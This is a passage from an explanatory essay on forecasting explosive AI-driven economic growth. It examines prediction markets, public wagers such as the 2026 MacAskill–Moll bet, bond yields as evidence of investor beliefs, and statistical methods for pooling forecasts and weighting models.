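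The same arithmetic keeps small probabilities too high. A trader certain that growth would stay below 30 percent until 2027 could earn only about 3 percent by betting on it. After Manifold ended a borrowing scheme, one user declined to tie up mana until 2030, even for a 15 percent return, in a market on whether China's GDP would overtake America's. The 3 percent price for hundredfold growth is therefore better evidence of how little traders gain by correcting it than of what they believe.

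Traders priced 30 percent growth at 36 percent before 2040 and 45 percent before 2043. Both prices could be right, although one trader called the difference an "arbitrage opportunity", because together they imply a 9 percent chance that such growth would first happen in the three years between.

### Who answers, and what they gain

Metaculus's growth questions have more participants than Manifold's markets, but a few people can still move them substantially. In Metaculus's *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, forecasters estimate how many operations the largest AI training run will use before explosive growth. Between February and June 2026, the number of forecasters rose from seven to eight, while the median rose 15-fold and the upper quartile about ten-million-fold. The question on 130 percent of peak output had 114 forecasters in both October 2025 and February 2026,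 but its median shifted to a date almost five years later. In Metaculus's *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, the median lag after AGI fell from 5.1 years in June 2026 to 3.4 in July, with only two more forecasters.

Participants also choose whether to forecast, and someone who considers 30 percent growth absurd has little reason to predict when it will happen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the volunteers in one survey of AI forecasts as mostly junior, with fairly short timelines and high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Metaculus's growth questions may attract a similar group. A few enthusiasts have also shaped the platforms' questions. Barnett, for example, wrote the main conditional question, co-wrote the one on transformative AI, and linked a Manifold market to his own bet.

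Metaculus has scheduled the conditional question to resolve in 2100, so forecasters may wait decades to learn whether they were right. If AI arrived in 2030, the question would resolve by about 2045, but that is still a long time to wait for points. Until then, forecasters aren't penalized for careless answers and have little reason to update old ones.

Forecasts also can't be scored if humanity goes extinct. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone before growth takes off, and a 58 percent chance of explosive growth if it doesn't. The overall chance of explosive growth is then about 52 percent, but the forecaster maximises their expected score by answering 58 percent, because they are scored only if people survive. Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1 percent, which would make this correction tiny. However,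 that forecast has the same flaw, because nobody could earn points for correctly predicting extinction.

### Track records on shorter questions

The platforms' main defence is their record on questions that have resolved. Manifold says its prices are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. It also says it beat every other prediction market on the 2022 US midterm elections and did about as well as the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Play-money markets can evidently be accurate when many people trade on an event that is weeks away.

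As evidence of its best forecasters' skill, Metaculus can cite *AI forecasting in 2026*, which combines several of the platform's own analyses and reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems in quarterly contests. Metaculus has also tried to make distant questions worth answering. For *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a tournament with forecasts up to 100 years ahead, it invited the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters to a private group and asked for clear reasoning as well as accuracy, because judges can assess reasoning without waiting a century. The tournament included Ryan Beck's question *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (2022), which covers 2032, 2052 and 2122 and had drawn 73 forecasters by September 2025.

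Questions about the next few years will better show how well these forecasters understand growth. In June 2026, Metaculus's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* had a median of 4.4 percent and an upper quartile of 6.0 percent. Forecasters also gave a 12 percent chance that the US will set a new annual growth record by 2030. The record is 8.7 percent, according to Manifold's copy of that question, *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record*. Accurate forecasts on these questions would show skill at predicting the early effects of AI, but they wouldn't test predictions about what happens after AGI, which Metaculus's median forecaster doesn't expect until November 2030.

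Calibration to within 4 percentage points is useful for a forecast near 50 percent but is almost no help with one near zero. If the true chance of hundredfold growth before 2027 was 1 in 10,000, Manifold's 3 percent was less than 3 points too high but 300 times the true chance. The market will almost certainly resolve "no" within weeks, but that result was likely under either probability, so it will do little to show which was closer.

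## Wagers and interest rates as evidence of the odds

People who bet their own money have more reason to be careful than Manifold's traders, who risk only mana. In August 2026, five people staked a total of $300,000 on whether, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will rise by 15 percent within a year. Investors in government bonds have far more at stake, and some economists think the bonds' interest rates show how likely investors consider explosive growth.

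### The 2026 wager

The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if growth is that fast. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll, who considers even 10 percent growth extremely unlikely in that period, win if it isn't. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which make up three separate bets at odds of 4:1:

| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
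|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

The event is much weaker than explosive growth. It needs half the growth rate, in one country, and a single year is enough.

GDP per person in some quarter has to be at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Like Metaculus's comparison with the previous peak, this keeps a mere rebound from a recession from qualifying. Under another clause, only humans count toward the population. If official statistics ever included AI systems, a country with as many AI workers as people would have half the GDP per person, and a doubling of output could look like no growth.

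The fast-growth side wins as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter. If none has appeared by early 2034, when the government first publishes figures for the end of 2033, the other side wins.

MacAskill stands to win $40,000 or lose $10,000. If p is the probability of fast growth, his average gain is

40,000p − 10,000(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 20 percent. Moll's average gain is the same sum with the signs reversed, so it is positive when p is below 20 percent. The terms call 20 percent the "implied probability", but neither man has to believe it. If MacAskill thought fast growth 40 percent likely and Moll thought it 2 percent likely, MacAskill would expect to gain $10,000 on average and Moll $9,000. They could also have made the same bet if their probabilities were 21 and 19 percent.

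In a large market, traders who thought 20 percent was too low would keep buying until the price rose. These five people only had to find odds everyone could accept, so the bet puts a lower limit on one side's probability and an upper limit on the other's. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the bet a genuine disagreement, and its author would side with Moll.

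### What a dollar is worth after a boom

The 20 percent assumes that a dollar is equally useful whether or not the economy takes off. But people who have become much richer gain less from another dollar. If a dollar in the fast-growth world is worth v times as much as a dollar in the ordinary world, the break-even probability is

1 / (1 + 4v)

| Value of a dollar after fast growth | Break-even probability |
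|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| 87% as much | 22% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |
| A tenth as much | 71% |

This adjustment applies to both sides of the bet. If a dollar is worth half as much after fast growth, the people betting on fast growth need to think it more than one-third likely for the bet to be worthwhile. Moll could think it 30 percent likely and still want to bet against it, because he would lose money only if growth were fast, when each dollar would be worth less to him.

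Economists often assume that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to a person's consumption, so it halves when consumption doubles. The bet pays out soon after the first year of fast growth, when the average American might be only about 15 percent richer. A dollar would then be worth about 0.87 times as much to them (v = 0.87), which barely changes the break-even probability. A v of one-half suits someone who expects the boom to continue or whose own investments would rise sharply. Fear of extinction lowers v further, because the bettor might not live to collect.

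MacAskill's case is different because, if he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety and governance or on existential risk. A dollar given to such a charity during a boom might do more good because the danger would be more urgent, or less good because the work would come too late or other donors would have become rich. If it did twice as much good, MacAskill's break-even probability would fall to 11 percent.

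The parties adjust the stakes for inflation and hold no money in escrow. This spares them from locking up money for seven years, but adds a risk that the loser won't pay. If each side saw a 10 percent chance of that, the fast-growth side would need to put the probability of fast growth above 22 percent to accept the bet, and the other side would need to put it below 18 percent. These people have reputations to protect, so the gap between those thresholds is probably smaller.

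### Earlier wagers

Matthew Barnett, who wrote Metaculus's main question on growth after human-level AI, made two similar bets in 2023. Caplan gives the terms of both. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later made a different kind of bet, which Caplan describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

| Wager | Event | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
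| Barnett v. Ted Sanders | GWP or world energy use exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | January 1, 2043 | $1,000 v. $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett v. Bryan Caplan | GWP exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | January 1, 2043 | $500 v. $2,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | GWP is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | 17% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US GDP per person is 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% |

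A 20 percent chance by the end of 2033, spread evenly over time, is about 3 percent a year, compared with 1.1 percent a year for Barnett's bets. The 2026 wager's shorter deadline therefore makes its odds more demanding, although the growth it requires is easier to reach.

Barnett's bets account for changes in the value of money by setting the stakes in shares. The loser pays what the original stake would be worth if it had been invested in an index fund of large American companies in July 2023. Suppose explosive growth made Barnett ten times richer, so that a dollar was worth a tenth as much to him. With fixed dollar stakes, he would need to think explosive growth 71 percent likely to break even. If the shares also became ten times as valuable, the two effects would cancel and the break-even probability would return to 20 percent.

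Caplan thinks Barnett ignores hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones. He asks how GWP could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to collect the right building permits. Caplan overstates the growth Barnett needs to win the bet, which is only 30 percent, but slow permits could prevent that too.

Karnofsky's bet covers both a boom and a catastrophe because he suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about the direction. For GWP to quadruple in 20 years, growth must average 7.2 percent a year. If growth stayed at 3 percent until 2040, it would then have to average about 26 percent a year for four years to reach the same level. If growth was otherwise 3 percent, a single year of 30 percent growth would win Barnett's bets but leave GWP at only about 2.3 times its 2024 level.

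Karnofsky's winnings would also be worth much less to him after a boom than after a collapse. The $5,000 is adjusted for inflation, but people four times as rich would value it a quarter as much, and people half as rich would value it twice as much. The break-even probability would be 44 percent if only a boom were possible and 9 percent if only a collapse were possible.

Caplan is the judge, and he has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as autonomous AI systems building things in space. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that GWP crossed either threshold. These terms slightly favour Karnofsky, so he could accept the bet while thinking explosive growth somewhat less likely than strict rules would require.

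### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 forum post that bond prices already contain a forecast of transformative AI. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either expectation makes lenders scarcer, so borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Forecasting is easier because the good and bad outcomes push rates in the same direction.

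The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey equation:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including the chance of dying), and g is the growth rate of consumption. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A θ of 1 means an extra dollar's value halves when consumption doubles, as in the wagers above. With θ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

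Those figures assume that everyone is certain about growth. Suppose instead that investors see a 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent in ten years and stays there for the next 20, and a 90 percent chance that it remains at 2 percent. Annual growth over the 30 years would average about 20 percent if the boom happens, and weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 3.8 percent. Putting 3.8 percent into the equation would raise the 30-year real rate from 3 to 4.8 percent.

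That answer is much too high, because bond buyers care about how useful the money will be when it arrives. After the boom, people would be about 230 times richer than today, so the bond's payment would be less than 1 percent as useful to them as in the ordinary case. A 10 percent chance of that makes the bond worth about 10 percent less today. Spread over 30 years, this raises the yearly rate by only about 0.35 percentage points, to 3.4 percent.

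More generally, if p is the chance that a boom or extinction makes the payment nearly worthless, and the bond lasts T years, the yearly rate rises by about

−ln(1 − p) / T

For a 30-year bond, a 20 percent chance of explosive growth adds 0.7 percentage points to the interest rate, a 50 percent chance adds 2.3, and a 90 percent chance adds 7.7. The effect is smaller if the growth starts shortly before the bond matures, because people haven't become much richer by then.

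This shortcut gives a rise of 3.3 points in the 30-year real interest rate, close to the 3.1 points that Chow and colleagues got from a fuller model. They used yearly chances of transformative AI based on Cotra's forecasts, which add up to about 63 percent over 30 years, and assumed that the AI would kill everyone in 15 percent of cases and raise growth to 30 percent in the rest. Their model gave a rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without transformative AI. With a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years, and the same yearly chance after that, the model added 13 points.

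The actual rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They concluded that investors either put very little probability on transformative AI within ten years or were badly wrong. But in their model, a 10 percent chance by 2043 raised the predicted rate by only half a point. The prediction was already more than a point too high without any AI, so the model can't be used to distinguish a 10 percent chance from zero.

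### The evidence on growth and rates

Economists have often found little connection between growth and real interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, blame poor measurement. Earlier work mostly estimated real rates by taking the interest rates on ordinary bonds and subtracting expected inflation, which it estimated from past inflation. Chow and coauthors instead used bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries.

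In data from inflation-linked bonds, real interest rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher in countries and periods with 1 point more expected growth. Comparisons of changes over time, which the researchers trust more, gave estimates averaging about 0.5 points. If that relationship held at extreme growth rates, certainty that growth would jump from 2 to 30 percent would raise real rates by about 15 points, roughly half of what the Ramsey equation gives with θ at 1.

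The direction of the relationship between expected growth and real rates is fairly consistent, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates. The data also contain no episode close to explosive growth.

Evidence about extinction is more indirect. People in Malawi saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that investors would notice a risk to everyone.

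Share prices would be harder to interpret. Explosive growth could raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make all shares worthless. Chow and colleagues add that a government might seize a company that developed transformative AI. This is also a problem for Barnett's bets, because the shares might not keep pace with everyone's income.

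### Interest rates in 2026

Real rates have risen since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument. In August 2026, investors bought 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). That yield was the highest in nearly 25 years. The ten-year real rate was 2.36 percent in mid-July, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), up from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

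If expectations of AI caused the whole increase in interest rates since 2022, the shortcut would give a 34 percent chance of a boom or extinction within 30 years, and the ten-year rate would give about a 7 percent chance within ten years. These numbers are mainly useful for testing very short timelines. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will make everyone many times richer by the early 2030s has to explain why the ten-year rate isn't far higher.

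Most of the increase probably has other causes. Tipswatch attributes this year's rise mainly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by governments and companies. In late September, the yield on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds reached its highest level since 2004. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) attributes this to renewed fear of inflation. But inflation can't be the whole explanation, because *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February was in real rates.

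AI may have raised interest rates by a different route, through corporate borrowing. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin noted that technology companies are borrowing huge sums to build data centres. Meta alone had issued a bond of roughly $27 billion. This borrowing raises rates now, even if the investors who buy the bonds expect ordinary growth.

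Halperin thinks current interest rates are strong evidence against 30 percent growth in the next few years, and that even growth above 10 percent would push rates up a lot. He doesn't think rates can distinguish 5 percent growth from 2 or 3 percent. He also thinks growth could accelerate rapidly in the long run if AI automates nearly all human work.

Davidson's 2021 estimate of about 30 percent by 2100 is easy to reconcile with these rates. If a third of that probability fell within the next 30 years, it would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate. That is less than the half-point rise in the rate between the February and August auctions.

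### Bond prices around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect explosive growth.

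To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a change as large as the real one was about 4 percent over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent over 30 days on either side. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus's forecast date for AGI moved earlier.

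A standard model implies that each release lowered either the yearly chance of extinction or a post-scarcity economy by about 0.1 percentage points, or expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points. The drops in the yearly chance add up to 2.9 points over all 30 releases, so it would have had to start at 2.9 percent or more, which amounts to about 59 percent over 30 years. Real interest rates in 2022 were too low to be consistent with a chance that high, so the standard model is probably the wrong way to interpret these results, unless news between releases pushed the chance back up.

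Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Good news about AI might make wealthy people richer, and they save more of what they gain. It might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default didn't move much around the releases.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, worked from an earlier version of the study and added models that anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, with an average across both close to zero. Yield changes also did not differ meaningfully between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Since open and closed models use similar technology, investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI, or the release dates may coincide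 with other news. Neither study gives usable odds of explosive growth, and together they make it doubtful that good news about AI reliably raises interest rates.

### Could rates stay low before a boom?

Interest rates could stay low even if AI speeds up growth, because the people who buy bonds may not be the people who get rich. Caleb Maresca has built a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had anticipated part of this objection, replying that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices and that growth of 30 percent would have to benefit nearly everyone. The first reply is weaker if the wealthy hold mainly shares and leave safe bonds to people who fear losing their jobs. The second depends on the gains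 spreading, which full automation doesn't guarantee.

Maresca's result also depends on the model's assumption about who gains, and Maresca gets the opposite result from another reasonable assumption. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and expectations of AI raise interest rates substantially.

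Another objection is that economic growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could remain valuable even to someone very rich. Chow and colleagues accept that real rates might not rise in that case, though they would still rise if people expected extinction. If an extra dollar did remain valuable, the break-even in the 2026 wager would also move back towards 20 percent.

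Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In a common version of the Ramsey equation, this effect subtracts half of θ² times the variance of growth. With θ at 1 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reduction is half a percentage point. That could mask the rise in rates from a 10 percent chance of a boom within 30 years, but not the rise from a high chance of an imminent one.

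The forum post *no the emh does not imply that markets have long agi* questions whether investors who expect AI soon would bet on it. (The "emh" is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect public information.) A bet that pays only after AI arrives ties up money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Such investors would do better to spend more now, but no one person's spending can move interest rates.

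Chow and colleagues pointed out that a bet can pay off before AI arrives, as soon as other investors change their minds. The 30-year inflation-linked bonds auctioned in February 2026 had lost about 10 percent of their price by August, before interest and inflation adjustments, after real yields rose by only half a percentage point. An investor who had bet against them would have made money without waiting for AGI. But if other investors noticed only once the boom or the disaster had begun, the profit would come too late to be much use.

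## How tails and doubt about models change the answer

A survey, a forecasting platform and a bond price can reflect the same beliefs but give different figures for future growth, because each combines the possibilities differently. When one possibility is 30 percent growth, the choice of method can change the forecast by a factor of 40.

### Mean and median

Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance that the world economy grows by 2 percent a year for 25 years, and a 10 percent chance that it grows by 30 percent a year. Output rises 1.6-fold in the first case and 706-fold in the second. The median is 1.6, because the first case covers more than half of the probability. The mean is

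0.9 × 1.64 + 0.1 × 706 = 72

There are other ways to average the same beliefs:

| Summary | Rise in output over 25 years | Equivalent steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.6 times | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean | 3.0 times | 4.5% |
| Average the two growth rates, then compound | 3.2 times | 4.8% |
| Mean | 72 times | 18.7% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the boom. Halving the boom's probability to 5 percent lowers the mean to 37, and raising growth in the boom to 40 percent a year increases it to about 450. Neither change affects the median. A forecaster who gives the boom no chance and one who gives it 49 percent would both report a median of 1.6, but their means would be 1.6 and 347.

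Asking forecasters for the mean may not solve this. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, cite experiments in which people estimated the medians of very lopsided samples fairly accurately, but gave estimates of the mean that were too close to the median. An economist asked for "expected growth" may therefore unintentionally leave out much of the tail.

The best summary depends on the decision. The median suits someone who wants a typical outcome, such as a finance ministry preparing an ordinary budget. The mean suits an investor who owns a fixed share of world output and values every dollar equally. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to consumption, as in the wagers, the geometric mean better measures how well off people will be. A government deciding whether to prepare for a boom needs the 10 percent itself, which none of these averages shows.

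### Discounting and fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same problem in climate policy, where today's costs bring benefits centuries later. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he imagined one future with enormous technological progress and another that is crowded, polluted and disappointing. Interest rates would be high in the first and low in the second. He argued that we should average the present value of a future dollar across such cases, instead of averaging the interest rates.

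If the interest rate is 2 percent in the ordinary case above and 30 percent in the boom, a dollar due in 25 years is worth 61 cents today in the ordinary case and about a seventh of a cent in the boom. The weighted average of these present values is 55 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 2.4 percent. Averaging the future values of a dollar invested today instead gives $72, which corresponds to a rate of 18.7 percent. As the horizon lengthens, the rate from averaging present values approaches the lowest possible rate, and the rate from averaging future values approaches the highest.

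Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolve the contradiction by adjusting for how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each case. Both methods then give the same rate, which falls over time towards the lowest of the possible rates. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to consumption, the 2.4 percent rate is right, because 706 dollars in the boom do only as much good as 1.64 dollars in the ordinary case. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth is therefore a poor reason to save much less for people living in 2050, even though it multiplies mean output by more than 40.

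In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) calls a tail fat if its probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. A normal curve with a known standard deviation has thin tails. Someone who has to estimate the standard deviation from a few observations must allow for the chance that the true value is larger, which turns the normal curve into a fat-tailed Student-t distribution. Weitzman (2005) had already applied this reasoning to forecasts of economic growth in *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*.

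With a normal curve, the constant-mean forecasts put the chance of 30 percent growth below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. If the forecaster had estimated the standard deviation from ten independent observations, the chance would be about 1 in 10 billion. That is still negligible, because the forecaster doubts only the standard deviation and not the model itself.

Fat tails can also make averages useless. If the logarithm of future output has a Student-t distribution, mean output is infinite. Weitzman was more concerned with the opposite tail, in which a catastrophe leaves people so poor that an extra unit of consumption is immensely valuable. He found that the expected value of that extra unit is also infinite, and that no finite amount of data changes this. But his result depends on allowing volatility to be arbitrarily large. *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?* makes more realistic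 assumptions about the volatility of consumption growth, and the averages become finite.

The practical problem remains even when the averages are finite. Ignoring everything beyond some point barely changes the result when the tails are thin, but when they are fat, the result may depend on the cut-off. This is why the 10 percent cap in the 2026 survey matters so much. Simulations can also miss the tail. If output has a 1 in 100,000 chance of rising a million-fold, that possibility adds 10 times the starting output to the mean, but a simulation with 10,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of never producing it.

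### One believer among ten

Disagreement between people raises a similar problem. Imagine a panel of ten forecasters who all think growth over the next 25 years will be either 2.5 or 30 percent a year. Nine give 30 percent growth a chance of 0.1 percent. The tenth, a believer in explosive growth, gives it 50 percent. There are at least four ways to pool their forecasts:

| Pooling rule | Chance of 30% growth | Mean growth rate | Mean rise in output over 25 years |
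|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 5.1% | 3.9% | 38 times |
| Average the quantiles | 0.1% | 3.9% | 3.4 times |
| Take the median | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6 times |
| Average the log-odds | 0.2% | 2.6% | 3.3 times |

Averaging the probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.1 percent, nearly all of it from the believer's estimate. The median is 0.1 percent, and would be the same even if the believer were certain.

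A quantile is the growth rate that a forecaster thinks has a given chance of not being exceeded. At the 40 percent quantile, everyone on this panel answers 2.5 percent. At the 80 percent quantile, the believer answers 30 percent and the others answer 2.5, so the average is 5.25 percent. All ten answer 30 percent only above the 99.9 percent quantile. The pooled forecast therefore puts a 49.9 percent probability on growth of 5.25 percent, a rate that nobody on the panel thinks is possible.

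Averaging the log-odds starts by turning each probability p into ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives −6.9 for each of the nine sceptics and 0 for the believer, so the average is −6.2, which converts back to a probability of 0.2 percent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The rule is very sensitive to small probabilities. If the sceptics had answered one in a million, the pooled chance would be 0.0004 percent, while averaging probabilities would still give 5 percent. A single answer of zero would make the pooled chance zero, unless someone else was certain of the opposite.

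The first two rows have equal mean growth rates because the two averaging rules always give the same mean. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves this, and also that averaging quantiles gives a narrower forecast. The difference in width matters because growth compounds, so 30 percent growth accounts for a far larger share of expected output than of the average growth rate.

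The choice also affected the 2026 survey. For their main results, Karger and colleagues took the median of the economists' 90th percentiles, which was 7.0 percent for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid AI progress. Averaging the economists' probabilities instead gave a 90th percentile of 8.4 percent. They used the average to show disagreement and cited work by Lichtendahl and coauthors as evidence that the medians may be more accurate.

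### Which rule forecasts better

Lichtendahl and coauthors tested the first two rules on forecasts of US GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. One reason is that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters produces a forecast that is too wide. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites later work by Busetti in which averaging quantiles also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases.

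Other evidence counts against averaging quantiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examines 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, a statistical test rejected the accuracy of the averaged quantiles at the 5 percent level. With more weight on experts who had performed well, the test rejected accuracy in only three. Experts are often overconfident, and averaging their quantiles preserves the overconfidence. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the choice between the two rules as an empirical question for each application and proposes a compromise.

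None of this tests how well the rules forecast explosive growth. The closest recent study is Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024), *Quantile combination*, which combines nine statistical models of US GDP growth from 1993 to 2019 and gives each model a different weight in different parts of the distribution. This worked better than the usual methods, especially in the tails. But the study's tails stop at the 10th and 90th percentiles because anything more extreme would have depended on one or two events, and there are no events of 30 percent growth to test against.

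So the choice has to depend more on why the forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging probabilities is correct when one expert or model applies and we don't know which. Averaging log-odds can be correct when the reports repeat the same evidence. If the reports rest on independent evidence, the correct rule is to multiply the odds and adjust for the starting probability.

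Economists who disagree about explosive growth have mostly seen the same growth data, so their forecasts are hardly independent evidence. They disagree about which model will describe an economy full of capable machines. This is a reason to average their probabilities, at least when estimating the chance of an extreme event. Averaging probabilities can also keep both peaks of two distant bell curves, while averaging quantiles merges them into one, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows. If growth will either stay ordinary or explode, the merged peak falls on growth rates in between, which nobody expects.

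Averaging, however, makes the result depend largely on who is on the panel. Replacing one sceptic with a second believer doubles the panel's probability to 10 percent without any new evidence. The median is much harder to manipulate. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that it is also better calibrated than the average when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but there is little reason to assume either here.

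Some forecasters also push pooled probabilities away from 50 percent, a practice called extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains that this often helps because each person usually knows something the others don't, so the group should be more confident than its average member. Doubling the panel's average log-odds would cut its probability from 0.2 percent to 1 in 250,000, which would be hard to justify for nine sceptics who share one argument.

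Better ways of pooling forecasts can't recover information that a survey didn't collect. Song and colleagues study how to combine several experts' intervals into one point forecast when the possible outcomes are bounded and nobody knows how the experts' information is related. For intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile, no rule has a better worst case than ignoring the experts and guessing the midpoint of the possible range. Typical cases are much better than the worst one, but asking experts for the probability of 30 percent growth would avoid the problem.

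### How much weight to give each model

Suppose one model gives explosive growth by 2100 a chance of 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ and another gives it 50 percent. A forecaster who puts 98 percent of the weight on the first and 2 percent on the second should report

0.98 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰ + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

or 1 percent. The first model's tiny probability makes no difference to the total, and neither would a chance of 1 in 10³⁰⁰. To report less than one in a million, the forecaster would have to be more than 99.9998 percent sure that the second model is wrong.

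In the long-run models covered earlier, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is practically zero for the constant-mean models, somewhat over 50 percent for Davidson's growth multiplier model, and over 90 percent for Roodman's. Someone who gives these models weights of 80, 15 and 5 percent thinks the constant-mean models are probably right, but would still put the probability of explosive growth at about 12 percent.

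Forecasters usually weight models by how well the models predicted past data. Suppose growth never accelerates in one model, while in a second, a permanent acceleration has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year. The chance of 75 steady years under the second model is 0.99⁷⁵, or 47 percent. If the second model started with a weight of 10 percent, those years would cut its weight to about 5 percent.

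But a model where growth accelerates only once machines can do nearly all work also predicts steady growth over those 75 years. The data fit that model as well as they fit constant growth, so its weight stays at 10 percent. A century of steady growth is evidence against acceleration in general, but hardly against acceleration caused by a technology that didn't yet exist.

Gollier and Weitzman make a similar point about returns on capital. Some past rates show no trend, but Gollier and Weitzman know of no theory that justifies projecting those rates into the distant future. Weitzman argues that forecasts of events outside all experience have to rely heavily on prior judgement. He gave equal weight to 22 studies of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and got roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. He presented these figures as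 crude because the studies differed in reliability.

Equal weights are even harder to defend for growth models, because many of them share the same assumption. If nine models assume constant technological progress and a tenth lets AI do research, the tenth gets 10 percent of the weight. Someone who published eight variants of the tenth model would raise the combined weight of models with AI research to 50 percent without learning anything about the economy. It makes more sense to weight the underlying ideas first and then divide each idea's weight among its versions.

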